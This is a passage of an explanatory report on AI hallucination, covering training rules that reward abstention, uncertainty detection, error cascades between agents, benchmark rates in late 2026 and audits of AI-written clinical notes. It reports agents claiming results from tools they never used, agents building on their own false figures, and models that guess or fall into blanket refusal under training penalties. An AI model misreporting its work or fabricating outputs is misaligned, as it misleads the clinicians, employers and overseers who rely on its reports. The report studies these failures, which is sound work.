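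The open-rubric experiment changed how researchers scored finished models, so it did not show whether scoring during training makes a model guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TruthRL* by training copies of the same small models under two scoring rules. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question and becomes more likely to give answers that score above the group's average. The first rule gave a right answer 1 point and everything else, including an abstention, −1. The second rule gave abstentions 0 instead.

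The results below are for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. All percentages are shares of all questions.

| Training | Documents supplied? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Neutral score for abstaining | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
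| Right-or-wrong scoring | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Neutral score for abstaining | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Right-or-wrong scoring eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts, and also increased the share of wrong answers when the model had no documents. The experiment makes the direct comparison that the theory paper lacks, though on a model far smaller than commercial models.

With documents supplied, the neutral score led the model to give 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. Right answers fell further on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. There, right answers dropped from 26.1% to 15.0% and wrong ones from 73.7% to 15.9%.

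A model can also reduce its errors by abstaining at random, but that would not change the share of its answers that are right. In this case, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 52% under right-or-wrong scoring to 70% with the neutral score, so the model was to some extent declining the questions it would have got wrong.

*KARL* (2026) reports that the same scoring rule can make a model stop answering altogether, an "abstention trap" that occurs early in training. When a group of answers contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so training makes them more common. If such groups dominate, the model stops answering before it has learned to find right answers. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, observed that abstaining became less common in groups with at least one right answer. The outcome probably depends on how often the model is right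 when training begins, which would explain why only the KARL team saw a collapse.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that a penalty for wrong answers can train a model to stop answering altogether. The experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,473 school mathematics problems. About 70% of its answers were right at the start. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model passed that level within 40 training steps and kept answering. With a penalty that required 90%, its accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in two runs, and it had stopped answering by step 80 in both. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to penalising errors, because a rule that rewards the right behaviour in a finished model may not produce that behaviour during training.

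Several teams have tried to avoid the trap by adjusting the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search the web, giving them more reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong, and reducing that reward if the model started refusing too much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model also became better at declining on two tests that were not used in its training.

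Commercial products still make both kinds of mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search the web and write reports, on 25 difficult questions that had an answer and 25 altered so that they had none. Google's Gemini agent rejected none of the impossible questions. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of them but got none of the answerable ones right. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on each set.

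### Can a model tell when it lacks an answer?

Abstention helps only if something distinguishes the questions a model will get wrong from those it will get right, and a comparison by Kalai and colleagues suggests that something does. With only the question as its prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% of all the questions right. When told to guess, it answered 98.5% but got only 21.8% of all the questions right. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess, so the questions it had declined were mostly ones it couldn't answer.

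The simplest way to look for such a signal is to ask the model how confident it is. This worked badly in mid-2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, where most models' stated confidence was off by more than 70 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues add that good calibration wouldn't rule out hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who ignores the confidence figure will still be misled.

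Comparing several answers to the same question is more informative. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The 2024 paper that defined confabulations as arbitrary errors developed the measure further and used it to detect them. The method asks the same question several times. A second model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "40 mg daily" and "one 40 mg tablet a day" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

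H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a nurse's question about the maximum dose of the invented blood pressure tablet gets these ten answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg a day | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 20 mg a day | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 80 mg a day | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

An entropy of 1.03 is close to the maximum for three groups, which is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the nurse should look up the dose. If all ten answers are 40 mg, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0.

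The entropy is also 0 if all ten answers are 80 mg, because the formula depends only on how the answers divide, not on whether they match the drug label. A model may repeat a falsehood because it was common in the training text, or because a wrong association is so strong that random sampling never produces anything else.

The open-rubric experiment gives an idea of how common these errors are, because the remedy lets a wrong answer through only when the model judges that its two attempts agree. It let through about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had already declined a third of the questions before the remedy, and its remaining errors may have been the more consistent ones. These figures are for obscure trivia and may differ for questions about drug doses or case law.

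Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of time and computing power. A follow-up method, semantic entropy probes, estimates the entropy from a single answer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Using a probe requires access to those hidden states, which customers of most commercial chatbots don't have.

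Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined the mechanism more closely in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One set of features, active by default, leads the model to decline a question. Features for familiar names suppress that set, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to say which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

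This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer. It also suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model had no suitable paper to offer. Because the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether the particular fact is, the same error could occur when a user asks about an obscure detail of a well-known drug's storage conditions.

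Probes can also predict errors when a model uses software tools. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model calls a tool that is unavailable or wrong for the task. It found that a model tends to produce the same tool name even when the list of tools is removed, and that errors rise when the real list conflicts with this default. Replacing the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name raised the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.7% to 50.4%. The error rates of four stronger recent models rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%.

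Probes on the hidden states of two models detected such conflicts in tool selection with about 86% accuracy. Among the conflicting requests, Llama chose a wrong tool in 81.2% of the fifth with the highest probe scores and 19.6% of the fifth with the lowest. Given one request that fails and one that succeeds, the probe scores the failing one higher 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores are good enough to decide which requests to check first, but they can't replace checking, because about one in five of the lowest-scoring requests still failed.

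Qi and colleagues also tested five existing methods for reducing tool errors. Errors fell by an average of 8 percentage points on the set-up for which the methods had been tuned, but rose by an average of about 2.7 points on the other five set-ups. No method lowered the overall average. A company that changes the names of its tools may therefore lose the benefit of a safeguard that passed its tests.

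### How one error spreads

An agent can use its own false statement as the starting point for the next step. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a report on Boeing that lists the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. A second agent uses this figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%. A third writes that the company "faced significant cost headwinds". A fourth, which checks the text only for internal consistency, approves it. Someone could have checked the first figure against the accounts in seconds, but tracing the claim about cost headwinds back to that figure takes more work.

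To measure this, they built a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) and gave it 140 questions about company filings. After the first stage, they planted 346 errors, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. They then tried to detect each error at every stage, using a GPT-4o judge that looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings and a simple program that compared numbers with the known correct values.

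| Text examined | GPT-4o judge | Number matching | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar state that every planted error was detectable at the first stage, but their table shows 97.7% (338 of 346). By the end, neither method found 82 of the errors, though some of these may no longer have been present. In a separate run with a different model and no checking, 39% of the planted errors dropped out before the final report, perhaps because the writer didn't use those figures. The fall in detection therefore overstates how many errors became hidden.

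They also compared checks at different points. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after every agent. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the comparison is unfair to the final check, which could only flag errors, not correct them. All the checks also used an answer key, which nobody has in real work. A better-supported finding is that the first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, when they were still plain figures that the program could match.

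Catching an error did not always repair the report. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed the hallucinated figure but the next agent failed to insert the correct one, so the figure was missing from the report.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, planted errors in the requests that agents send to their tools. Gurram ran the same task twice with the same model, once normally and once with a single wrong but valid detail in the first request, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's identifier. The tools were simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops, so a program could work out the correct result and check the outcome.

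Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the planted detail raised the share of failed tasks from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the requests in the altered run went through without an error message, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 286 tasks that succeeded without the planted detail but failed with it, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the request with the correct detail, even though the results it received were for the wrong city or patient.

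Of the seven models, neither of the two that seemed unaffected was robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out no tool request in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt, and it failed about 95% of the tasks with or without the alterations. Gurram had earlier put the overall effect at only 3.4 points, using other language models as judges. Those judges compared answers with task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which don't contain the correct temperature. A company that uses one model to grade another could overlook most of the damage in the same way.

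Some agents also reported results from tools they had never used. The share of runs with such reports ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, an open model. The software around the model caused much of this. When a model's text contained both a tool request and a final answer, the software ended the run without carrying out the request, so the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool. Qwen2.5-14B used its tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with its standard interface. Engineers can therefore fix part of the problem without retraining the model, and a log of tool calls would expose these fabrications.

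Gurram also tested a monitor that makes an agent abstain after repeated tool errors or when its answer contains a number that no tool returned. At first, the monitor seemed to cut wrong answers by GPT-4o-mini from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. On a stricter check, the model without the monitor had failed 100 of the 186 tasks on which the monitor made it abstain. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 failures, so the monitor was no better than chance at identifying likely failures and reduced errors by making the agent answer less often.

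### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly what is wrong and where, but the errors may differ from those that models make unaided. Singh and Pawar changed numbers by large amounts and did not test changes under 5%, which would be harder to catch. Gurram always altered a critical detail in the first request, where it could do the most damage. A model's own mistake, unlike a planted one, usually fits what the model would predict anyway, so the agent may be even less likely to correct it.

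Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, studied natural errors instead. They gave an agent 346 questions about proteins, and it failed 141. For each failure, they replaced a false claim in the agent's working with a verified correction, then reran the agent from that point. If it then reached the right answer, they counted the failure as repaired.

| Type of error | Failures | Repaired |
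|---|---|---|
| Right evidence, wrongly connected to the answer | 68 | 33 (49%) |
| False factual claim | 36 | 13 (36%) |
| All failures, including other types | 141 | 65 (46%) |

Feng and colleagues conclude that factual errors are the hardest to repair because later steps inherit the false premise. The explanation is plausible, but with so few cases a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The overall failure rate is more reliable, and it shows that the agent still failed more than half the time even after someone found a false claim and supplied the correct one. Repairs almost never worked for concepts that came up rarely. Anyone who corrects an agent midway therefore still has to check what it does next.

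Natural errors also spread less often than the planting experiments might suggest. On 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations, Zhan and colleagues found that between 22% and 32% of the claims made by six research agents were fabricated or cited the wrong source. Yet for the five agents whose plans they could examine, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier false claim. Most false claims did not affect later plans, probably because they concerned side details. The rate covers only planned steps, not false conclusions drawn from false claims. The errors also add up over a long task, since at 1.8% an agent that plans 50 steps will base about one of them on a false claim.

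Given these results, the planting experiments can be used to estimate how much damage an error does once it reaches an important step, but not how often errors reach one. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work, so a reviewer with little time would do well to start with the figures and sources those agents collected first. This advice may not suit Salesforce's agent, where more than 40% of the errors came in the final third.

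## Benchmarks: how often current models invent answers

Most published hallucination rates come from benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models. The rates differ widely, even for a single model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a stated hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% within three hours, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement. In the same edit, OpenAI lowered the rate it gave for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. On 9 September the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 51%.

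Both figures may be correct. Tests ask different questions, and they also divide the number of false answers by different totals.

### Three denominators

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong | 320 | 50 | 80 |
| Declined | 80 | 450 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 32% | 5% | 8% |
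| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 35% | 9% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 10% | 80% |

Model A is more accurate than model B, with 100 more right answers, but it also gives 270 more false ones. Models A and C have the same rate in the last row, although A gives four times as many false answers as C.

An employer can use false answers as a share of all questions to estimate how many false answers to expect from a given amount of work. A worker who already has an answer from the model needs false answers as a share of questions attempted, which is the chance that an answer the model gave is false. False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often the model guesses wrongly, rather than holding back, when it lacks the answer. If that share is 80%, the model guesses wrongly four times for every time it holds back.

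In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had almost the same accuracy. But of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, to 99%, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Even specialist publications confuse these totals. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the 88% hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a share of all its answers, but the model got 54% of the questions right. The 88% applies only to the other 46%, so Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

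### Rates in late 2026

The 88% and the 51% come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

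If a is accuracy, h the hallucination rate and N the net score, all written as fractions, then

a = (N + h)/(1 + h)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 0.48 and a rate of 0.50, which imply an accuracy of about 65%. The rates for Opus 5.5 and Google's two models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

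| Model and reasoning setting | Date | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 17 Nov 2026 | ≈65–79% | 59% | ≈12–21% | ≈14–24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | late 2026 | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% | ≈13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 28 Oct 2026 | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | ≈21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 28 Oct 2026 | 58% | 11% | ≈5% | ≈7% |
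| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 28 Oct 2026 | 48% | 4% | ≈2% | ≈4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has a range because Artificial Analysis ranked its accuracy second to Fable 5.2's but did not give the number. Its accuracy is therefore between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model could not answer, so it is measured on different questions for each model. Those questions made up a fifth of the test for Fable 5.2 and more than half for Argon. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer false answers, because it knows more and so has fewer questions left to guess on. A low rate also doesn't imply much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

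To choose between these models, a buyer has to decide how much a false answer costs. The penalty formula from the theory of scoring can be applied to the same figures, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. The approximate scores per 100 questions are:

| Model | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 44 | 17 |
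| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best choice when a false answer does as much harm as a right one does good. When a false answer does three times as much harm, Fable 5.2 is level with both Google models. At nine times, Argon scores highest, although it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. These scores assume that the models would behave as they did on the test, but some would probably abstain more if the question stated the penalty, as the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment generally did.

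### Documents, legal work and medical conversations

Hallucination rates are far lower on tests that supply a document and ask for a summary. The search company Vectara runs a leaderboard based on such a test. Each model summarises a set of documents using only what they contain, and a second model, trained for the purpose, judges whether each summary agrees with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries judged to disagree with their source. In 2026, small models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had rates of 3–4%.

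A rate per summary differs from a rate per statement. If each summary contains ten statements, and each statement has a 0.4% chance of being unfaithful, about 4% of summaries will contain at least one unfaithful statement. Longer summaries with the same error rate per statement would contain one more often. The test also doesn't catch omissions, or mistakes in the document itself.

Models do much worse on tests that also check for completeness. In GDP.pdf, they work from long professional documents and must meet detailed criteria for each task. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4%, in line with the best results so far, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts. The failure rate isn't a hallucination rate, because a model can fail through faulty reasoning or an omission without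 inventing a fact.

A newer model can also omit more than an older one. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis found it more likely to leave out key facts.

In law, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal software company Harvey has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of requirements. Since version 1.1, Artificial Analysis also compares the work with the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even when the work meets every requirement. This is close to how a court would treat a brief that argues well from an invented case. However, each task's single score combines invented facts with other failures, so it doesn't measure a hallucination rate either.

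Models are harder to test in conversation because the facts arrive in pieces. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a complete medical case and removes a laboratory or imaging result, inserts a contradictory statement, or holds evidence back until a later turn. In one example, the record suggests that a patient's hepatitis tests were negative, but an inserted line reports a positive result for hepatitis B. A careful model would point out the conflict and recommend another test.

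Ding and colleagues then follow any unsupported claim through the conversation to see whether the model repeats it or uses it as evidence for the diagnosis. The disruptions mainly made models worse at noticing contradictions, revising a diagnosis and correcting claims they had invented. The final answer could still appear well supported, so a doctor who reads only the conclusion may miss a claim that the model invented several turns earlier.

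Long answers with web search remain error-prone too. Zhan and colleagues tested six research agents on difficult questions and measured the share of claims that were bad. The lowest rate was 22%, which would mean 11 bad claims in a report with 50. Ordinary questions should cause fewer errors.

### The trend since 2023

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in November 2025. Only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13. About a year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67. The share of all questions that the leading model got wrong fell from about 40% to about 12%.

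The real improvement is probably larger, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. The change should have had little effect on hallucination rates, since a question that every model answers correctly is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% before the revision and 50% after.

Models' tendency to guess has fallen less steadily. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate at about 50%, 38 points lower than its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro's. Argon's rate was then 4%, but the rate rose to 11% with the next model, Carbon, while accuracy improved by 10 points. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with accuracy 4 points higher, so the number of false answers fell by more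 than 44%. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%. A company that upgrades to a newer model from the same vendor can't assume that the new model will guess less.

The evidence from before 2025 is thinner. When Vectara's leaderboard began in November 2023, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3% and a Google chat model had a rate of 27%. Vectara switched to longer and harder documents in late 2025, so those figures aren't comparable with the newer leaderboard, where the lowest rate is 1.8%, for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that hallucinations had generally become less likely, which fits the later results on recall.

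AA-Omniscience may have changed what developers aim for. Its results feed into a widely followed overall index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. The index doesn't favour guessing, despite the larger weight on accuracy. If Carbon had guessed on every question it left unanswered and got a fifth of them right, it would have gained about 0.7 index points for accuracy and lost about 4.4 for hallucination. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed would have rewarded the same change.

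### Reasoning and search

Many current models let users or developers choose how long the model reasons before answering. On AA-Omniscience, extra reasoning has no consistent benefit. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Raising Fable 5.2's effort from high to maximum increased its accuracy from 77% to 79%, while the share of all questions it got wrong stayed at 12–13%.

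This makes sense for questions of recall. Reasoning helps when the answer follows from what the model has learned, as in DeepSeek-R1's letter counting, but it can't recover a date the model never learned. It may even produce a plausible argument for a guess the model would otherwise not have given, which could explain Carbon's result.

Search can supply a missing fact, but its effect on errors depends on what the model does when the documents don't answer the question. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, documents raised the share of right answers in all three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They greatly reduced wrong answers only in the version trained with right-or-wrong scoring, which almost never abstained. The other two versions abstained less when they had documents, so they gave about as many wrong answers as they did without them. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and stronger ones may make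 better use of the documents they find.

### Limits of the tests

Most of these rates come from short questions with one known answer. Researchers need known answers to grade thousands of responses, but compliance officers often ask questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a new product falls under an old rule. A model that is good at recalling the date of a law can also be bad at applying the law.

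Models usually do the grading as well. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the Google model that graded AA-Omniscience with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgement. Together with other changes made at the same time, the switch moved most models by less than a point on the overall index. Grading is fairly easy when the grader is given the correct answer, but harder for a long report or a medical conversation, where the grader has to decide which claims matter and whether a source supports them.

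Leaked questions could also inflate scores if models saw the answers in training. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. If many models had memorised the published answers, the public scores would be higher. An average can still hide a leak that affects one or two models.

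AA-Omniscience asks each of its 3,000 questions only once. With that many questions, chance alone could move an accuracy of 58% by about 2 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap between rates of 11% and 50%. But a single run can't show whether a model that answers a question correctly once will do so again. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Even a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 90% chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

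None of these rates measures harm. Artificial Analysis breaks its scores down by field, so a hospital can see how models compare on health questions, but a wrong drug approval date lowers a model's score as much as a wrong dose.

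## Audits and incident records in medicine, law and government

In an expert audit, clinicians or lawyers compare a tool's output with the patient's chart or the text of the law, and often judge how serious each mistake is. Incident records contain errors discovered after a person had signed, filed or published them.

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, sells a tool that summarizes an inpatient's chart for the doctor. A preprint from August 2026 evaluates the tool at Mount Sinai, a group of seven hospitals in New York. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results, which cover 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

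The researchers built an automated detector because checking so many summaries by hand would have taken clinicians a very long time. It splits each summary into single claims, such as "the patient takes warfarin", and judges them one by one. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in a typical summary.

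Yesil Science treats every flagged statement as fabricated, which assumes that the detector is always right. The detector agreed with the physicians on 286 of 295 statements (96.95%), but if 12% of statements are hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with them 88% of the time. The true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and about 15% if they were all misses. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs on unusual patients.

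False alarms can be common in this kind of work. Gao and colleagues at Duke University built Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's chart, and had a model judge its answers. Human reviewers found support in the chart for most of the claims the judge had marked as errors. The 12% is therefore best read as provisional.

Like any test built to find false statements, the detector misses omissions. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes, but a doctor would want most of the chart left out because many notes are old or repetitive. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* also describes a tool for summarising recent data. Finding important omissions would require checking the other 94% for information the doctor needed, such as an allergy or a failed treatment.

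The researchers also had the tool produce 385 summaries a second time. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate if they include different facts, but a doctor who reads only one may miss something in the other. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

### AI-written clinical notes

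AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, produced with 18 combinations of models and instructions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. That is about one serious hallucination in every 155 sentences. The omission rate, as a share of sentences in the consultation transcripts, was 3.45%.

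*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a far higher rate, with hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits at a San Francisco hospital. Much of the gap comes from counting summaries instead of sentences. At 1.47% per sentence, a 37-sentence note would have a 42% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Reviewers rated the errors' potential harm at an average of 0.57 on a seven-point scale, and only three errors reached 4, the level for possible permanent harm.

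A more recent study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. The researchers' software proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 that seemed important. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. Fox works at Composo, which evaluates AI output and so has an interest in showing that such evaluation is needed, but the range is so wide that it hardly supports any single alarming figure.

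*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper, reports that two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, although a doctor can't examine a patient's abdomen by telephone. In another consultation, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then took it back, but two products recorded it as given. A doctor reading the notes later would have no reason to doubt either entry.

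Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in one earlier study. Omissions made up only 23.1% of all the errors they counted, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits, but that share falls whenever an auditor counts more errors of other kinds, even if the notes leave out just as much.

Both numbers may be too low. The companion paper found that AI judges did little better than chance at spotting omissions, and suggests this is because "an omission leaves no text to point at". Hospitals that use a model to check their notes could therefore miss the errors that human auditors find most often.

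| Output audited | Unit counted | Hallucinations or failures | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic chart summaries, as reported by Yesil Science | Statements | 11.79% flagged | Not covered by the detector |
| Notes in Asgari and colleagues' audit | Sentences | 1.47% hallucinated | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| GPT-4 emergency summaries, Kornblith | Summaries | 42% with a hallucination | 47% with an omission |
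| Three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues | Notes | 31.3% with a verified failure of any kind | 15.4% with an omission |

### Comparison with doctors' own notes

A hospital can judge these rates only if it knows how often doctors make the same mistakes. In a study at five London hospital sites, practising physicians reviewed 649 discharge summaries written by clinicians and 645 drafted by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewers gave 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 26.2% of the AI drafts. The study used past admissions with a median stay of three days, so it provides little evidence about patients who spend weeks in intensive care.

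Other comparisons favour the doctors slightly. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, though the physicians' versions were a little more complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Residents at NYU Langone Health in New York changed less of the text when they started from an AI draft, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in those notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The results probably differ because hospitals' own notes differ in quality, so an AI draft can be better than a summary written in a hurry by a tired doctor but worse than one written carefully.

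Clinicians correct many AI errors before signing, but they are much better at finding some kinds than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that included 58 AI-assisted documents. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. None of the final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers considered seriously consequential.

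Memory may explain the difference. A doctor who treated a child an hour ago knows that nobody applied a splint, so an invented splint stands out. A wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like routine vocabulary. "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate, magnesium sulfate or multiple sclerosis, and a reader who knows which one is meant may pass over the wrong words. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts contained an invented splint. Five of six physicians deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

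In a study of live use summarised by epocrates (2026), Grolleau and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use AI-written summaries "with minimal safety risk". Physicians reported the safety outcomes themselves, so the results would exclude any errors they did not notice.

### How legal research tools go wrong

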